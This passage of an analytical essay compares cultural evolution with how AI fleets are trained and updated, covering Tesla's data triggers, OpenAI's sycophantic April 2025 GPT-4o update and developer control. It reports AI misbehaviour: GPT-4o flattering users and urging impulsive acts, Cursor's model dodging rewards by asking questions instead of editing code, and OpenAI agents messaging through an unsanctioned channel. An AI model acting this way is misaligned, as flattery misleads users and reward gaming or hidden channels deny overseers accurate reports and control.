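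*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) adds to the model an AI system that learns from the whole population at once, and examines what happens if using it affects people's own ability to learn. A retrained fleet could face the same difficulty, because users who stop checking its work also stop supplying the corrections its successor would learn from.

Choosing whom to copy is another solution. In *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution*, Cox and Adams (2026) simulated agents that are each a single artificial neuron with two adjustable weights. Each agent receives mixtures of two hidden signals and adjusts its weights until its output tracks one of them. One signal is easier to find because its distribution is further from a bell curve. Of 100 agents that learned alone, 70 settled on the easier signal and 30 on the harder one. When agents instead switched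 at random between learning alone and learning from a randomly chosen agent, all of them ended up with the easier signal, including those that had begun with the harder one.

The result reversed when agents learned more from good teachers. Cox and Adams multiplied the strength of each lesson by a factor they call "Light". In their largest simulation it was

2(cos φ)^5.5

where φ is the angle between the teacher's weights and the harder solution. A teacher that has found the harder signal teaches at twice the normal strength, and one halfway between the two solutions teaches at about 0.3 times the normal strength. A teacher with the easier signal stands at 90 degrees and teaches nothing. With this factor, one agent that knew the harder signal converted the other 99.

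Cox and Adams call this rather surprising, because each of the 99 looked at another of them 99% of the time. But the factor had made those lessons almost worthless, so the pioneer was practically the only teacher. The factor also depends on somebody already knowing the right answer. Cox and Adams chose the harder signal as the useful one "rather arbitrarily", and suggest that Light could stand for prestige, trust or science. With only two solutions, the population could improve only once, so this is weak evidence that improvements would keep accumulating. The simulation does show how much depends on the rule for picking teachers. A fleet's developer has to write that rule without knowing the answer in advance.

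### Tesla's triggers

Tesla had to make these choices for its cars long before language models worked as agents. Karpathy, who was then at Tesla, explained in 2021 how the company collected examples for a network that detects objects around the car. Most driving is uneventful, so engineers wrote "triggers", rules that mark a moment as worth collecting. Some triggers fired on disagreements, for instance between two cameras or between the cameras and the radar. Others marked situations engineers expected to be difficult, such as entering a tunnel or meeting a car with objects on top. Developing the triggers took four months, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021). Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* reports that there were 221.

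Tesla installed each new version of the network in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where it ran without controlling the car. The engineers compared its output with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. They corrected the errors, added similar examples to the data and retrained. After seven rounds they had one million 10-second videos, or about 2,800 hours. If each of Tesla's roughly one million cars drove for an hour a day, the videos would amount to about 0.3% of one day's driving.

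An audience member asked whether Tesla could automate writing triggers. Karpathy thought this would be very tricky, because the difficulty of tunnels is something "you as a person have to intuit". The fleet could therefore learn mostly from problems an engineer had already thought of. Dynamically Typed suggests a candidate for the 222nd trigger, a truck carrying traffic lights that are switched off. Nobody would write that rule until they had seen or imagined such a truck. A general rule might still catch it if the network mistook the lights for installed ones and the driver ignored them.

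Tesla has since come to rely less on predicting which clips will be useful. By 2025 it had moved to one large network that takes in camera video and produces the car's next action. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, listed three ways of finding useful clips. The company still uses explicit triggers, but it also uses small neural networks that look for particular scenarios, and it constantly compares the model's predictions with what happened. Teslarati reports that the fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, or about 4.4 million hours. That is six times what 30,000 AI agents would work in a day.

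Comparing predictions with events can reveal a problem that nobody had listed, but it shows only that the driver and the network disagreed, not which was right. Somebody still has to separate the good examples from the bad. A driver who swerves may have seen a dog or may have been looking at a phone. Elluswamy said in June 2026 that some drivers "do horrible things for no good reason", according to the transcript of *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026).

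People at Tesla also still choose what to emphasise. According to the release notes for an April 2026 version, in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), training on hard examples from the fleet improved the handling of complicated traffic lights. For small animals, Tesla concentrated the training on harder cases and added rewards for proactive safety. Potholes are just as real a problem, but avoiding them was still listed as an upcoming improvement.

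Tesla can use its past failures to help decide which networks to release. It has built a simulator that generates video for all eight of the car's cameras and responds to the network's steering, so engineers can test a new network on an old incident. In one incident, the car had passed too close to a pedestrian, and in the simulation the newer network moved aside much earlier. Human societies can't rerun their failures this way. For example, a village that has given up a dangerous recipe can't test each new cook on the meal that made people ill.

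### The update that flattered users

Tesla's main concern is what its triggers miss. The problems with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o came from what the company rewarded and what it chose to release. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, with some rewards for correct or safe answers and others for answers users like. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from becoming sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger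 and urged them into impulsive actions.

A small example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for half, the flattering one scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever ratings count for more than a third. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its own.

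The update then did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. But the release process had no test for sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they couldn't point to a failed test. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed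 too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

Although both sources are OpenAI's own accounts, and its explanation of the cause was an early assessment, they describe an unusually clear failure of selection. Millions of users could influence the choice through their ratings, but OpenAI combined those ratings into one score and applied the result to everyone. In a society, people who enjoy flattery can seek out flatterers and others can avoid them, so one group's taste doesn't change who everyone else spends time with in a matter of days.

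### Steps that nobody can explain

The expert testers had noticed something real but couldn't justify it. A central selector might discard useful practices because no one can justify them, and some anthropologists think human culture depends on such practices.

Henrich's best-known example is manioc, or cassava, a root whose bitter varieties contain cyanide. He told Patel that rinsing bitter cassava a little makes it taste better and may let people eat it, but that cyanide will accumulate in their bodies over the long run. Peoples in South America developed a much longer process that prevents this. A cook who judged by taste alone would have no reason to carry out the later steps. Henrich thinks the full method spread as he described for other recipes, by people copying healthier households. When the plant reached Africa, people there ate it without the full treatment and developed goitre,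 a swelling of the thyroid gland.

Critics doubt that the process developed so blindly. Badly prepared bitter cassava can make people ill within hours, so a careful cook could learn from mistakes. Growers in the Amazon also bred the plant over thousands of years, which would have been hard to do without knowing which qualities they wanted. On this view, people experimented deliberately and kept what worked, and later generations sometimes forgot the reasons. Some critics also conjecture that Amazonian peoples may have evolved a better tolerance for cyanide.

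The two accounts may apply to different steps. People could learn from sudden illness which steps prevent acute poisoning, but not which ones prevent slow accumulation. The African evidence suggests that people did not quickly work out the slow effect. But it can't show how Amazonians worked it out, and hungry farmers may have skipped steps they knew about because the work took too long.

Derex and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment published in 2019. Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track by moving four weights along its spokes. They worked in chains, and each person saw the previous person's last wheels and their speeds. The wheels became faster along the chains, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve. In another version, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. These theories were often incomplete and tended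 to narrow what the next person tried.

This is good evidence that a technology can improve without anyone understanding it, at least when it has few parts and the speed of every attempt is measured. It also suggests a risk for developers who keep only what agents can explain. A reviewer who filtered the records for sound reasoning could throw out a step that works for reasons nobody knows, and agents could pick up a mistaken theory from written notes along with a good design.

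Developers increasingly train on outcomes, which also strengthens the steps nobody can explain. Elluswamy makes a related argument about learning from drivers. A car should sometimes move into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle if the road ahead is clear, but he thinks it is very hard to write down how bad a puddle is compared with that risk. A network trained on enough human driving can learn the judgement without a rule. His example concerns imitation, though, and a network that imitates people also learns the habits of bad drivers. Rewarding outcomes would help separate good judgement from bad habits.

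Outcome training may pick up effects that human culture finds only slowly. Suppose an odd extra step raises an agent's success rate from 80% to 81%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 25,000 attempts with the step and 25,000 without it. A large fleet could finish that comparison in a day, while a village could never run it.

The comparison needs some copies to leave the step out, and identical copies may all do the same thing. It also needs an outcome that arrives in time and measures the right thing. Thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o were like judging cassava by its taste, because they recorded whether people liked an answer, not how it affected them over the following months. If a developer also penalises long or slow work, as it reasonably might to save money, training would tend to remove any step whose benefit isn't measured. An outcome-based reward therefore protects unexplained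 practices only when their benefits show up in the measured outcomes.

### One chooser or many

The strongest argument for central control is that a developer can remove a harmful habit everywhere. OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o for all its users in about a day. When Cursor's model learned to avoid bad rewards by asking questions instead of editing code, the company changed the reward, which corrected the habit for all its customers. Human societies have no comparable way to correct a habit. Americans went on eating untreated corn for years while pellagra spread, and no authority could have changed how every household cooked at once.

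Control over releases also keeps safety tests valid between updates, because today's models change only in separate, controlled steps, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes.

The same power spreads mistakes. When a village adopts a bad recipe, it harms itself, and comparison with its neighbours may eventually reveal the problem. A developer loses that comparison if it replaces every copy of a model at once instead of keeping the old one running for some users. OpenAI's error was easy to see because sycophancy shows up in ordinary conversation. If the update had instead made the model slightly worse at spotting rare bugs, it could have remained in use for months, and the next model would have learned from its records.

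Mistakes are also hard to undo without losing useful learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a developer can delete a harmful document that a model looks up, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The dependable remedy is to go back to an earlier version, which discards an update's good lessons along with its bad ones. When OpenAI did this in April 2025, it probably lost some of the improvements in memory and fresher data that it had wanted. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more useful learning a developer has to discard to undo it.

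Central control works well for failures that people notice quickly and can measure, but badly for slow or subtle failures. A developer could reduce the risk from these by releasing new versions gradually and keeping old ones in use, which would also preserve some of the variation that a single release removes.

### Where the developer's control ends

A developer's choices don't bind everyone who uses or builds AI. Several things limit them:

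- Rival developers log, filter and reward differently. A useful habit that one company discards may survive at another, and so may a harmful one. Competition gives customers some choice about whom to follow, though models from different companies resemble one another enough to weaken the benefit.
- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, have no central release decision after publication. Moonshot can't recall the copies of Kimi K2.5 on which Cursor built its own model. Anyone may keep an old version, retrain it and pass it on, so a flaw can persist in versions that the original developer has never seen.
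- Users and their employers keep their own memory files. Restoring old weights does not erase notes that an agent wrote in the meantime, and a later model may read them and carry on. OpenAI found that users' memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse. Each customer decides which notes to keep, so this part of a fleet's knowledge has many choosers, as a human culture does.
- Agents may pass information to one another without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents shared messages through a channel that the company had not sanctioned.

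Future systems that keep learning while in use would weaken control further, because they would change between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant whose weights shift whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. When it refuses a request, some users insist that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. After thousands of such exchanges, the assistant refuses less often. Nobody attacked it and nobody at the company chose the change, but its users have in effect selected the new behaviour without knowing it. Proposed remedies include logging everything the system learns and retesting it whenever it drifts too far from the version that passed its tests, but none is fully developed.
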